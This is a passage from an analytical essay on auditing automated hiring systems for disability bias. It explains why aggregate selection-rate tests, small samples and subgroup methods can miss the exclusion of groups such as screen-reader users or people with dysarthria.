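
The ratio of selection rates is still 1. At the ordinary rate of 2%, two of the 100 technology users and 18 of the other 900 would have had interviews. Two extra interviews among the 900 made up for the two that the technology users lost.

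The two extra interviews could easily come from luck. If 900 applicants each have a 2% chance of an interview, 20 or more will get one about a third of the time. The extra interviews could also come from an attempt to be fair. If the developers add the same small bonus to every disabled applicant's score, it lifts those just below the cut-off, but the slow technology users rank too low to benefit.

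### How large a sub-group can go missing

Concealment doesn't depend on the other disabled applicants doing better than average, because auditors usually tolerate some gap. Call the selection rate of people without disabilities s. Suppose the system chooses most disabled applicants at this same rate but never chooses anyone from one sub-group. The sub-group adds nothing to the average, so the rate for all disabled applicants is (1 − w) × s. Dividing by s gives the ratio:

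ratio = 1 − w

Under a four-fifths test, the employer passes if the ratio, 1 − w, is at least 0.8, so w can be as high as 20%. Over the 20 vacancies, a system could automatically reject 200 of the 1,000 disabled applicants, whatever they knew, and the ratio would still be 0.8. Assistive technology users are only 10% of the disabled applicants, so rejecting all of them gives a ratio of 0.9, which passes. Pooling more vacancies would not expose the problem, because 0.9 is the true ratio and more data would only make the auditor more certain of it.

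The limit changes if the other disabled applicants do better or worse than the ordinary rate. The table gives the rate they would need for the employer to pass, as a multiple of the rate for people without disabilities.

| Share of disabled applicants shut out | Ratio if the rest do as well as everyone else | Multiple the rest need for a ratio of 0.8 | Multiple the rest need for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
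| 5% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

In the top row, the employer could exclude one disabled applicant in twenty, select the rest at a rate 16% below that of non-disabled applicants, and still pass. In the bottom row, it could pass only by favouring the remaining disabled applicants quite heavily, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

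Several excluded sub-groups can also fit under the limit together, since their shares add up (as long as nobody is in two of them). Milder harm is even easier to miss. If the system chooses a sub-group at half the ordinary rate instead of excluding it, the ratio is 1 − w/2, and the employer still passes when the sub-group makes up as much as 40% of disabled applicants.

The size of w also depends on whom the employer counts as disabled. Trewin cites a US Census Bureau estimate that one in five people in the United States has some form of disability. At that rate, 200 of the 1,000 applicants would be disabled instead of 50, and the five technology users would be 2.5% of the disabled applicants. Excluding all five would then leave a ratio of about 0.98. So a broad definition of disability, which is usually the more inclusive choice, makes this kind of exclusion harder to see.

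### Simpson's paradox and fairness gerrymandering

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total, though people sometimes use the term for any misleading average. Suppose an employer recruits for a warehouse and an office. The warehouse interviews 25 of 100 disabled applicants (25%) and 200 of 1,000 others (20%). The office interviews 27 of 900 disabled applicants (3%) and 20 of 1,000 others (2%). Disabled applicants do better in both places. But overall, the employer interviews 5.2% of them and 11% of the others, because most disabled applicants applied to the office, where few people get interviews.

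An auditor can resolve this by comparing disabled and non-disabled applicants within each job. That comparison would not reveal the exclusion of assistive technology users, because the inaccessible test excludes them from every job and the other disabled applicants still raise the group's average within each one. The auditor would have to divide the disabled applicants into sub-groups, which requires knowing what equipment each person used.

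In research on algorithms, fairness gerrymandering occurs when a system meets a fairness condition for each of several broad groups but breaks it badly for people who belong to a particular combination of them. The name comes from drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Suppose an employer has 20,000 applicants, half of them women, and 1,000 of the applicants are disabled, half of them women. If the employer interviews 200 women, none of them disabled, and 200 men, 20 of them disabled, it meets parity for women and for disabled people without interviewing any of the 500 disabled women.

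It is hard to imagine that happening without someone arranging it. In Trewin's example the exclusion is unintended, and the employer may not know that anyone used a screen reader. The averages work the same way in both cases, so the selection rates alone don't reveal intent. But intent affects how large the excluded group can be. An employer trying to hide an exclusion can raise the other disabled applicants' rate as far as it needs to, as in the bottom row of the table above, whereas an accidental exclusion will usually stay hidden only if the sub-group is fairly small.

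### Speech recognition and speech impairments

This matters only if real tools treat some disabled people much worse than others. The best measurements of this difference come from speech recognition. Software that scores recorded interviews may judge the words an applicant uses, which it must first transcribe.

The standard measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the top systems average about 4.4% on a widely used set of recordings. The best system's rate is around 2% on speech read aloud and between 5% and 12% on spontaneous speech, which is closer to an interview.

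People with dysarthria are harder to understand because illness or injury has affected their control of the muscles used in speaking. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of people with dysarthria. The leading services got 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild cases, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severe cases.

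This gap, from 2% to 51%, lies entirely within one diagnosis. The sample had only eight speakers, two with mild dysarthria, two with moderate and four with severe. The exact figures could change a good deal with other speakers, but a gap this large is unlikely to disappear.

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent speech recognition systems on 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. None of the systems had been adapted to such speech. The best had an error rate of about 13%, and one older model reached 39%. Errors rose sharply with severity on every system, most steeply for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

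The 13% is itself an aggregate figure. If a vendor quoted it as the error rate for disabled speakers, it would be far too high for someone with mild Parkinson's disease, far too low for someone with severe cerebral palsy, and wrong for most disabled people, whose speech is typical.

Some rough numbers show how this could pass unnoticed in hiring. Alsayegh and Masood give an estimate that 170 people in every 100,000 have dysarthria, which would be about two of Trewin's 1,000 applicants. Suppose both have severe dysarthria, with half of their words transcribed wrongly, and the software transcribes the other 48 disabled applicants as well as anyone else. The average error rate for the 50 disabled applicants is then about 6%, against 4.4% for everyone else. If the system rejects the two every time because their transcripts make no sense, the ratio of selection rates is 0.96. (The real share could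 be smaller, since many people with dysarthria are past working age and many cases are mild.)

The pattern differs by impairment. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites an earlier study with word error rates of 15% to 34% for older adults with normal cognition, depending on the task, and 23% to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. These ranges overlap, and even the older adults with normal cognition had much higher error rates than the speakers on general benchmarks. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) reports an allegation that HireVue's interview technology, used by the software company Intuit, works worse for deaf and non-white applicants. Public Justice is one of the groups that filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights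 agency, so this is one side's account.

Training can narrow these gaps. When Moure and colleagues gave one model further training on recordings from people with these conditions, its error rate fell from about 14% to 7% on speakers it had not heard before. Across ten models without such training, adding the speaker's diagnosis made little difference or made the transcripts worse, and a false diagnosis did about as well as the true one. Software is therefore unlikely to make good use of an applicant's disclosed speech impairment unless someone has trained it to.

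### Video interviews and the Emotify complaint

Disabled job seekers expect hiring software to treat them unequally. For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, 11 in focus groups and eight individually. They discussed recorded video interviews that software assesses from things like facial expressions, voice and choice of words. The researchers showed participants a vendor's marketing video and explained how such systems arrive at a score.

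Participants thought that a person with a speech impairment would do badly where the software scored the voice, while a wheelchair user whose disability didn't affect communication would be at less risk. One neurodivergent participant with a mobility impairment said the software "would dock me points for those autistic traits", meaning an unusual tone and trouble with eye contact. Another finds eye contact painful, but only on some days. Ten of the 19 reported more than one disability, so dividing disabled applicants into distinct sub-groups would not be easy even with full information.

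These are expectations, and only nine participants had taken such an interview. The study is mainly useful for suggesting where a vendor should look, because participants could name specific signals that would count against certain people.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) makes a similar point in a recent complaint. On 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California branch asked the state's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" that the ACLU alleges closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. The ACLU also argues that a test so likely to reveal a disability probably breaks the ban on asking about disabilities before a job offer.

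Criteria Corp's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) explains the test's three parts. In one, candidates see 30 faces, one at a time, and have three seconds to decide whether a word matches the emotion on each. The other two use written situations and allow up to a minute for each question. Candidates receive a percentile score, which ranks them against thousands of people who took the test before. Criteria describes this comparison group by sex, age and ethnicity, but not by disability.

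Whether Emotify excludes good workers depends partly on how well it predicts their work. Criteria Corp cites research linking emotional intelligence to job performance in several occupations, but its own evidence in the brief is weaker. In a sample of 931 people, those with higher scores reported less conflict at work. The correlation was −0.19, so the scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict. The ACLU's release has no figures on how autistic people score on Emotify or how many of them employers have rejected.

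Criteria does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint, but Criteria Corp's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements*, which predates it, accepts part of the concern. The guide states that testing an autistic candidate's emotional intelligence "would not be appropriate" if the candidate explains that they have difficulty reading other people's emotions. It says the employer should leave out the test and could move the candidate to the next stage. The guide makes employers responsible for such adjustments and recommends asking for medical documentation, though candidates who don't want to tell the employer about their condition can speak to Criteria's psychologists instead.

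So the remedy helps only autistic applicants who speak up, and it could also hide the exclusion of those who don't. Suppose 100 autistic people apply, and half of all applicants normally pass the Emotify stage. Fifty disclose their autism and go straight through, while the other 50 take the test and fail. The pass rate for autistic applicants is 50%, the same as for everyone else. Even an auditor who checked autistic applicants separately would find nothing wrong.

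### The aggregate test as a first alarm

A defender of aggregate tests can reply that nobody should expect them to find everything. The tests are cheap to run, need only one fact about each applicant, and are good at detecting barriers that affect many disabled people at once. Suppose the scoring model rejects everyone with a long gap in their CV, and 30% of disabled applicants have one. If few other applicants do, the ratio will be about 0.7, which fails the test. An employer that never calculated the ratio might never have noticed the barrier.

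The test is worth running, but a pass doesn't show that the system treats every disabled group fairly. If New York's audits had included disability, an employer could have published a ratio of 0.9 for a system that rejected every screen reader user.

Raising the threshold would help only a little. At 0.95, the test should in principle catch the exclusion of any sub-group that makes up more than 5% of disabled applicants. But over 20 vacancies, each disabled interviewee changes the ratio by about 0.05, so a fair employer could fail the test because one fewer disabled applicant was interviewed by chance. Speech recognition is easier to check because a vendor can recruit speakers with particular impairments instead of waiting for applicants, then publish the error rate for the worst-served group alongside the average.

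The value of the alarm also depends on how the employer responds to it. Over 20 vacancies, the system that rejects people for gaps in their CVs shuts out 300 of the 1,000 disabled applicants and interviews 14 of the other 700, for a ratio of about 0.69. The employer could find the rule about gaps and remove it, or it could give three of the interview places to the next disabled applicants in the existing ranking, all of whom have unbroken CVs. The second response raises the ratio to 0.84 and the employer passes, but the 300 are still shut out.

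## Why testing each sub-group runs out of data

An auditor who worries that a passing ratio hides an excluded sub-group can calculate each sub-group's selection rate. Trewin calls this impractical, and a calculation using the same example shows how much more data the auditor would need.

A fair random draw leaves out all five assistive technology users about 90% of the time, and all 50 disabled applicants about 35% of the time. If a single shortlist includes none of the five, the auditor therefore can't tell whether the draw was fair or the system always rejects them. Only a shortlist that includes a technology user is informative, because it rules out total exclusion.

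More vacancies help, but slowly. Across 20 vacancies with 100 applications from technology users in total, a fair system still picks none of them about 13% of the time. About one fair employer in eight would therefore have the same record as an employer whose test shuts technology users out.

### How many people it takes

By convention, statisticians count a result as evidence against a system if a fair one would produce it less than 5% of the time. If every applicant has a 2% chance, the probability that none of n people gets an interview is:

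0.98ⁿ

The probability that chance alone would leave no technology users on the shortlists drops below 5% once 149 of them have applied. With five technology users per vacancy, the auditor needs 30 vacancies before such a result is statistically significant. Many tests also treat surprisingly high rates as evidence and split the 5% between the two directions, which raises the number of applicants needed to 183.

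The difficulty is mostly that few applicants are selected. If half of all applicants went through, a fair draw would reject all five technology users only about 3% of the time, so one vacancy would provide enough data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this limit changes with the rejection rate. When a system rejects half of all applicants, at least nine rejections in a group of ten are needed to count as evidence. When it rejects 90%, even the rejection of a whole group counts as evidence only if the group has at least 35 members. So if an employer uses an online test to halve the field before drawing up the shortlist, the auditor should look at the test stage first.

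Total exclusion is also the easiest kind of harm to detect. Suppose the test is merely awkward with a screen reader, and technology users get interviews at a rate of 1.6% instead of 2%, which is exactly four-fifths. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The auditor therefore needs about 17,300 people in each group. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

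In Trewin's example the comparison group is everybody else, so it is far larger than the sub-group. This roughly halves the number of technology users needed, but the numbers are still hopeless for a single employer:

| True selection rate of technology users | Technology users needed | Vacancies, at five per vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 183 | 37 |
| 1% | about 1,300 | about 260 |
| 1.6% | about 9,000 | about 1,800 |

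An employer filling one such post a week would take about 35 years to reach the bottom row, and would presumably replace the test before then.

Larger datasets outside hiring have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' medical risks, simulated how often an audit would detect a gap of 0.05 in a measure of unequal error rates. The audit detected it 9% of the time with 500 people per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. (The text gives 8,000 as the number needed for 80%, but the simulation suggests something nearer 10,000.) None of the 78 sub-groups in the data had 8,000 people. The median size was 308, and the smallest sub-group, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

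### Too many combinations

The auditor also has to decide which sub-groups to test. Suppose the employer records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they use a screen reader, are deaf, or have dyslexia. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and 1,023 of those combinations include at least one "yes". With Trewin's 50 disabled applicants, nearly all of these 1,023 sub-groups would be empty.

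Even with plenty of people in every combination, testing them all would produce false alarms. A test at the 5% level flags a fair system 5% of the time, so 1,023 tests of a fair system would produce about 51. If the system did mistreat one group, the auditor would have to distinguish that alarm from the false ones.

The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The simplest version divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. Detecting total exclusion then requires 492 people in the sub-group instead of 149. A milder version, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of one vendor's hiring recommendations across many employers, reports its results for race with and without this correction.

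In Trewin's example, hundreds of sub-group tests would probably flag nothing, because a test for low selection rates can't flag a sub-group with fewer than 149 members, even if the system selects none of them.

Ten traits is also a short list. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 sub-groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, leaving out age and disability. Adding the ten disability traits would give more than 2.6 million.

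### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

One influential definition deals with small groups by giving them less weight. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to rule out fairness gerrymandering with a condition that covers many overlapping sub-groups at once. Their version of statistical parity scores each sub-group as follows:

score = (sub-group's share of all applicants) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate)

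A system passes if no sub-group scores above a chosen limit. In Trewin's example, technology users are 0.5% of applicants and excluding them creates a gap of 2 percentage points, so their score is 0.005 × 0.02, or 0.0001.

To catch this, the auditor would need a limit below 0.0001. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the shortlist has 11 women and nine men. The women's rate is 2.2% against 2% overall, so their score is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.001, ten times that of the excluded technology users. With a limit strict enough to protect the five, the auditor would have to reject every shortlist that wasn't split exactly ten and ten.

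Multiplying the score by the 1,000 applicants gives the number of interviews that have gone to the wrong group, which is easier to interpret. The technology users are short by a tenth of an interview per vacancy, while the women have one too many. An auditor who cares about the total number of misplaced interviews might reasonably start with the women, but the measure doesn't reflect that the women's surplus is probably luck or that the technology users have no chance at any vacancy.

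No auditor can demand equal treatment for every conceivable sub-group, because any imperfect system is "unfair" to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the definition to sub-groups that simple rules on recorded attributes can describe. They weight each score by the group's share because they need to estimate all the scores from the same data. An estimated selection rate for five people has a typical error of about 6 percentage points, which would dominate the results. Multiplying by the group's 0.5% share reduces the error to 0.0003. With the weighting, an auditor can estimate the scores of a huge number of sub-groups from one reasonably large dataset, all to within the same small margin, though Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that this means ignoring groups that are small enough. For the five-person group, even the reduced error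 of 0.0003 is three times the score the auditor would be looking for.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness tests are meant to protect. If one group is ten times smaller than another, the system can treat it ten times worse and still pass. With a limit of 0.01, any group below 1% of the population has no protection, and that includes technology users, who make up 0.5%.

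They add that the weighting discourages employers from collecting data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for one group. If that group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.007, the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share of the data. If the developers gather more data and the group grows to 20%, the score rises to 0.14, even though the model treats the group no worse. By the same logic, an employer that persuaded more applicants to disclose their disabilities would do worse on its audit.

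Their own proposal is to ask whether the system performs well enough for each group, and to state who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" assumes that the system is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" assumes the reverse. With five technology users, the optimist will always pass the system and the pessimist will always fail it, so the starting assumption decides the result. I think this improves on the weighted score in one respect, because nobody could mistake the result for a finding about the five users.

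The formula that Himmelreich and colleagues offer as an illustration is also unreliable when the observed rate is zero. It estimates the margin of error from that rate, so the margin is zero too. Applied literally, it would lead us to conclude that a system violates parity after a single rejection. Exact calculations, like the one that gave 149, avoid this problem.

### Pooling vacancies and employers

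One remedy is to collect more data. One employer may never test 183 technology users, but a vendor that supplies its test to hundreds of employers will reach that number quickly.

Even a very large dataset can include few people from a small group. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at 0.295 times the rate of men, but the data included only 285 of them, so Galdón-Clavell treats the estimate as limited. A gap that wide is probably not all due to chance, but the true ratio could be quite different.

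Pooling vacancies can also create or hide a gap when some jobs are easier to get than others, as in the warehouse and office example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* argues that auditors of a vendor should analyse each position separately. That may be feasible for race, but with five technology users per vacancy, the auditor again has too little data.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, a method from medical statistics, can get around this problem. For each vacancy, the auditor calculates how many technology users a fair system would be expected to select, which is 0.1 in Trewin's example. Over 30 vacancies the expected total is three, and the auditor compares this with the actual total. The test compares applicants only with others for the same job, but combines the evidence from all the vacancies.

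Pooling works best if the barrier is the same everywhere. Suppose half the employers in the pool use an accessible version of the test and the other half use one that shuts technology users out. The average selection rate for technology users is then 1%, and the auditor needs about 1,300 of them instead of 183. If the vendor records which version each employer used, the auditor can separate the two groups, and 183 technology users who took the inaccessible version are enough. Pooling is therefore most useful to an auditor who already suspects what is wrong.

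### Borrowing strength from other groups

Survey statisticians have long had to estimate figures for places where they interviewed only a few people. Their usual answer is to pull each uncertain estimate towards what the other places suggest. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this to measuring how well AI systems handle different kinds of task. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is:

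estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (result predicted from the other groups)

The weight w is σ² ÷ (σ² + d), where σ² measures how much groups truly differ and d measures how much chance affects this group's result. A large group has a small d, so its estimate depends almost entirely on its own result. On a benchmark and on real conversations graded by people, the smoothed estimates were more accurate than the unsmoothed ones.

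The method does badly at finding an excluded group. Suppose true selection rates typically differ between sub-groups by about one percentage point, and that the system never selects a technology user:

| Technology users in the data | Weight on their own result | Estimated selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.3% |

With five people, the model estimates almost exactly the ordinary rate, because it assumes that technology users are much like everyone else. A plain test would detect the exclusion long before the group's own data dominated the model's estimate. Kawano and colleagues warn that the model's assumptions matter most in small groups, whose estimates borrow most from other groups' data.

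They also describe a version that borrows mainly from related groups, which suits disability better. A model could pull the estimate for screen reader users towards the one for magnifier users instead of the one for wheelchair users. But somebody has to decide first which groups are related, and the right grouping depends on the barrier. For an inaccessible website, screen reader users belong with people who navigate by keyboard alone. For a video interview scored on eye contact, they may belong with autistic applicants.

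Starting without such an assumption also causes problems. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test, which begins with a range of plausible rates and updates it as results come in. By default, it treats every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. After five technology users and no interviews, this gives a best guess of 14%, seven times the ordinary rate, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 46%. The wide range reflects how little data there is, but the best guess is implausible when only 20 of 1,000 applicants are shortlisted. The auditor can start from past results instead, but must then decide again whose results to use.

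None of these models corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Kawano and colleagues show this with ratings of chatbot conversations, where they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest. The resulting error did not shrink as they added data, and the stated margins of error became increasingly misleading. Applicants who disclose a disability are not a random sample of disabled applicants, so a vendor with thousands of disclosures could still get a precise but wrong estimate.

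### Searching for the worst-off group

An auditor can have a program look for the sub-group with the worst results instead of choosing sub-groups in advance. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) builds on one such method, called Bias Scan. Bias Scan starts with one sub-group, then takes one attribute at a time and finds the set of values that makes the group's results look most unusual, holding the other attributes fixed. It repeats this until no change makes the results look more unusual, then restarts from other sub-groups in case the first search missed a more unusual one.

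This saves much computing, which matters because Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst sub-group is intractable in the worst case. Newer tools are also designed to need less data. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, finds heavily biased sub-groups with fewer samples than earlier measures of the distance between two datasets need. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) uses a similar search to assess the quality of a dataset rather than the fairness of a system.

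When many sub-groups are tested, the worst result is usually bad by chance. If 1,000 disabled applicants across 20 vacancies are divided into ten sub-groups of 100, each sub-group has a 13% chance of getting no interviews even under a perfectly fair system. About three times out of four, at least one of the ten will get none, and a scan would report that sub-group as totally excluded.

Menghani and colleagues deal with this by randomization. Their program generates many artificial datasets in which the system is fair, runs the whole search on each, and checks whether the worst group in the real data looks worse than the worst groups in the artificial data. That is the right comparison, but it means a sub-group of 100 with no interviews will rarely stand out. The scan saves the auditor from guessing which group to test, but it needs more evidence about that group. It can also search only recorded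 attributes, and employers rarely record what equipment applicants used.

Summary figures exaggerate in the same way. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of how much results vary between groups come out too high on average, because they count luck as disparity. For one measure, the variance, they give the exact relation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average variance due to luck

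In the ten sub-groups of 100, chance alone makes the selection rates differ by about 1.4 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. The remedy is to estimate how much of the measured difference is due to chance and subtract it. Lum and colleagues also had to correct the margin of error, because the usual way of calculating it resamples the data, which adds more random variation. On a standard dataset about incomes, the uncorrected measure showed significant differences between groups and the corrected one did not.

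The correction prevents false accusations, but it can't reveal an exclusion. If the system shuts out one of the ten sub-groups and treats the other nine normally, the true variance is about 0.00004 and luck adds about 0.00018. Even after the auditor subtracts the average amount of luck, the random error in the result is still larger than the true variance.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies the same caution to training. Its method penalises a model for a gap between groups mainly when the gap is larger than chance would explain. On a small German credit dataset, where almost no gap was that large, this preserved the model's accuracy, while an otherwise identical method that penalised every apparent gap made its predictions much worse. The drawback is that the method often misses real gaps in small groups. In a controlled experiment with a real gap of 15 percentage points, the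 test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five relevant members and in about 95% when it had 120. The gap in Trewin's example can't exceed about two points, so even 120 people would not be enough to confirm it reliably.

Researchers agree more on this problem than on what to do about it. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concedes that leaving out small sub-groups is a real failing of the technical approach, but still sees merit in testing every sub-group that is large enough. That seems right, provided the auditor lists the groups left out. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups unresolved, which is more accurate than calling them fairly treated.

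### What educational and employment testers did

Psychologists who design tests met this shortage decades before anyone audited hiring software. In 1977, US regulations on disability discrimination told colleges receiving federal money not to use admission tests that disproportionately harmed disabled applicants unless they had validated the tests by showing that scores predict how well students do. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied whether testers could comply. Its 1982 report, *Ability Testing of Handicapped People*, concluded that testers did not yet have the evidence or methods to comply fully.

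Validating each version of the test for each disability at each college was impossible, largely because so few students took each version. A college might admit a handful of blind students in a year, and one might have taken the test in Braille, another in large print and a third with someone reading the questions aloud.

The panel called for research, and the Educational Testing Service, which ran the main admission tests, took part in a series of studies that Warren Willingham and colleagues collected in *Testing Handicapped People* (1988). Pooling students across colleges made some comparisons possible. Students with learning disabilities who took the tests with extra time tended to get lower college grades than their scores predicted. They may have had too much time on the test or too little support at college. Researchers could not tell which from the pooled figures alone, and the answer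 matters to a student asking for extra time.

Employment testers had too few people to study even without dividing them by disability. Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Vern Urry showed in 1976 that typical studies of whether a test predicted job performance were too small to detect a real relationship reliably. Schmidt and Hunter later argued that differences in results between workplaces were mostly due to chance, so testers could pool the results. Pooling became a standard approach, and it is reasonable when a test works in much the same way for most people. That assumption is weakest for disabled applicants, since a test may measure knowledge in one person and, in another, how well a screen reader works with the website.

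The 1999 edition of the American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* asked those who modify a test for disabled people to investigate its validity "when sample sizes permit". For many disabilities, the samples will never be large enough, so testers rely heavily on other evidence, such as whether a question requires sight when the job doesn't, and on trying out the material with disabled people before using it.

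*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. When an auditor suspects harm to a group too small to test, the paper recommends examining how the procedure reaches its decisions, what information it uses, how a disability could affect that information, and what the organisation is known to do. In Trewin's example, an auditor could read the scoring rules and see that slow answers lower the score, or submit matched cases that differ only in timing. Either check could expose the fault before any technology user applied.

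## Differences between groups and the trade-off with merit

Even with complete records on disability and enough applicants to rule out chance, an employer that selected disabled applicants at a lower rate would not know from the rates alone whether it had treated them unfairly. The test might have been inaccessible, or a smaller share of the disabled applicants might have been able to do the job. Parity requires equal selection rates in both cases. Trewin objects that parity "cannot accommodate genuine differences between groups" and does not guarantee that the most qualified people are selected.

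How serious this objection is depends on where the difference comes from and how many places the employer has to fill.

### Three reasons for a lower score

Sometimes a test measures the disability instead of the skill. The EEOC's guidance *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) describes a business that requires a score of 90% on a video game that tests memory. A blind applicant can't see the screen to play, but may have a very good memory and be able to do a job that requires it. Even if validation studies have shown that the game measures memory accurately for most people, that evidence doesn't apply to this applicant. An accessible memory test would remove the gap, because it doesn't come from a difference in ability.

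In other cases, the test correctly predicts how someone would do under ordinary working conditions, but that person would not have to work under them. The EEOC's example is an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scores badly on the ability to ignore distractions. This applicant might struggle in a noisy office, but the difficulty may disappear with a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones. Rewriting the test would not help, since it measured distractibility correctly, so the employer has to ask how the applicant would do with the accommodation.

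A genuine difference is one that remains after the employer has made the test accessible and provided any required accommodations. Suppose a fire service needs recruits who can carry heavy equipment up several flights of stairs. People with some heart, lung or joint conditions will fail a test of this more often than others, and there may be no equipment that closes the gap. Under the EEOC's guidance, an employer never has to lower its performance standards or remove an essential function of the job as an accommodation.

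Even a real difference between groups is only a difference between averages. The textbook chapter *Relative Notions of Fairness* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) also uses firefighters as an example. It notes that people might object if a fire service excluded women on the assumption that they are less strong, when it could give every applicant a fitness test. The same applies to disability. An applicant with dyslexia has no particular reason to do badly on a stair-climbing test, so the average for disabled applicants is a poor guide to their result.

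All three causes can affect one selection process. The fire service might also set a timed written test on safety rules, which could underrate the applicant with dyslexia. It might reject someone with diabetes because of its shift pattern, when changing the break times would solve the problem. An auditor who compares selection rates sees only the combined effect of the three causes.

There is some evidence that employers treat disabled people worse than their abilities warrant. In a study by Ameri and colleagues, fictional applicants for accounting jobs got fewer replies when they disclosed a disability that should not have limited their work. Trewin cites a 2017 study by Kruse, Schur and colleagues, which found that differences in productivity could not explain the pay gap between people with and without disabilities. Neither finding rules out a real difference between the groups in their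 ability to do a particular job, such as firefighting.

### The argument that parity costs merit

The main argument against parity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Places should go to the best-qualified applicants.
2. Groups may differ in how many well-qualified people they include.
3. Parity fixes each group's share of the places without regard to qualifications.
4. So where groups do differ, parity passes over better-qualified applicants.

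Moritz Hardt (2016) made this argument bluntly in a blog post, *Approaching Fairness*. He imagined a program that predicts perfectly who will buy an advertised product. Showing the advertisement only to those people hardly seems discriminatory. But interest in a product usually varies between groups, so the program would select the groups at different rates, which parity forbids. Hardt concluded that parity "cripples machine learning" and that any paper adopting it as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed". He later proposed equal opportunity as an alternative, with Price and Srebro.

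Hardt also thought that parity could not be repaired, because it is both too weak and too strong. It allows an employer to choose badly within a group, and a looser condition would too. It also forbids the perfect predictor, as would a stricter condition. Hardt accepted that parity is reasonable in some applications but named none.

The third premise is true by definition, since the formula for parity includes no measure of ability. But it implies less than it seems to, because parity fixes only how many people come from each group, and the employer can still choose the strongest people within each. A careful employer loses at most the difference in ability between the last few people it would have chosen and the people who replace them.

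The second premise is more plausible for disability than for race or gender. Foulds and Pan point out that there is little scientific evidence of biological differences in ability between racial or gender groups (*Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, a reply to Hardt and other critics). That claim does not hold for disability in general, because an impairment usually limits some function. Whether the limit matters depends on the job and the accommodations. The difference among applicants may also be much smaller than the difference in the population, because people with serious joint conditions, for example, will mostly not try to become firefighters.

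The first premise sounds obvious, but "best qualified" can mean more than one thing. If it means "has the highest predicted performance", an employer could justify marking down every disabled applicant. Suppose disabled applicants really are half a standard deviation less able on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and in the usual bell-shaped distribution someone half a standard deviation below the average scores lower than about 69% of people.) No test is perfectly reliable, so the most accurate guess about a person's ability combines their score with their group's average:

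expected ability = r × own score + (1 − r) × group's average ability

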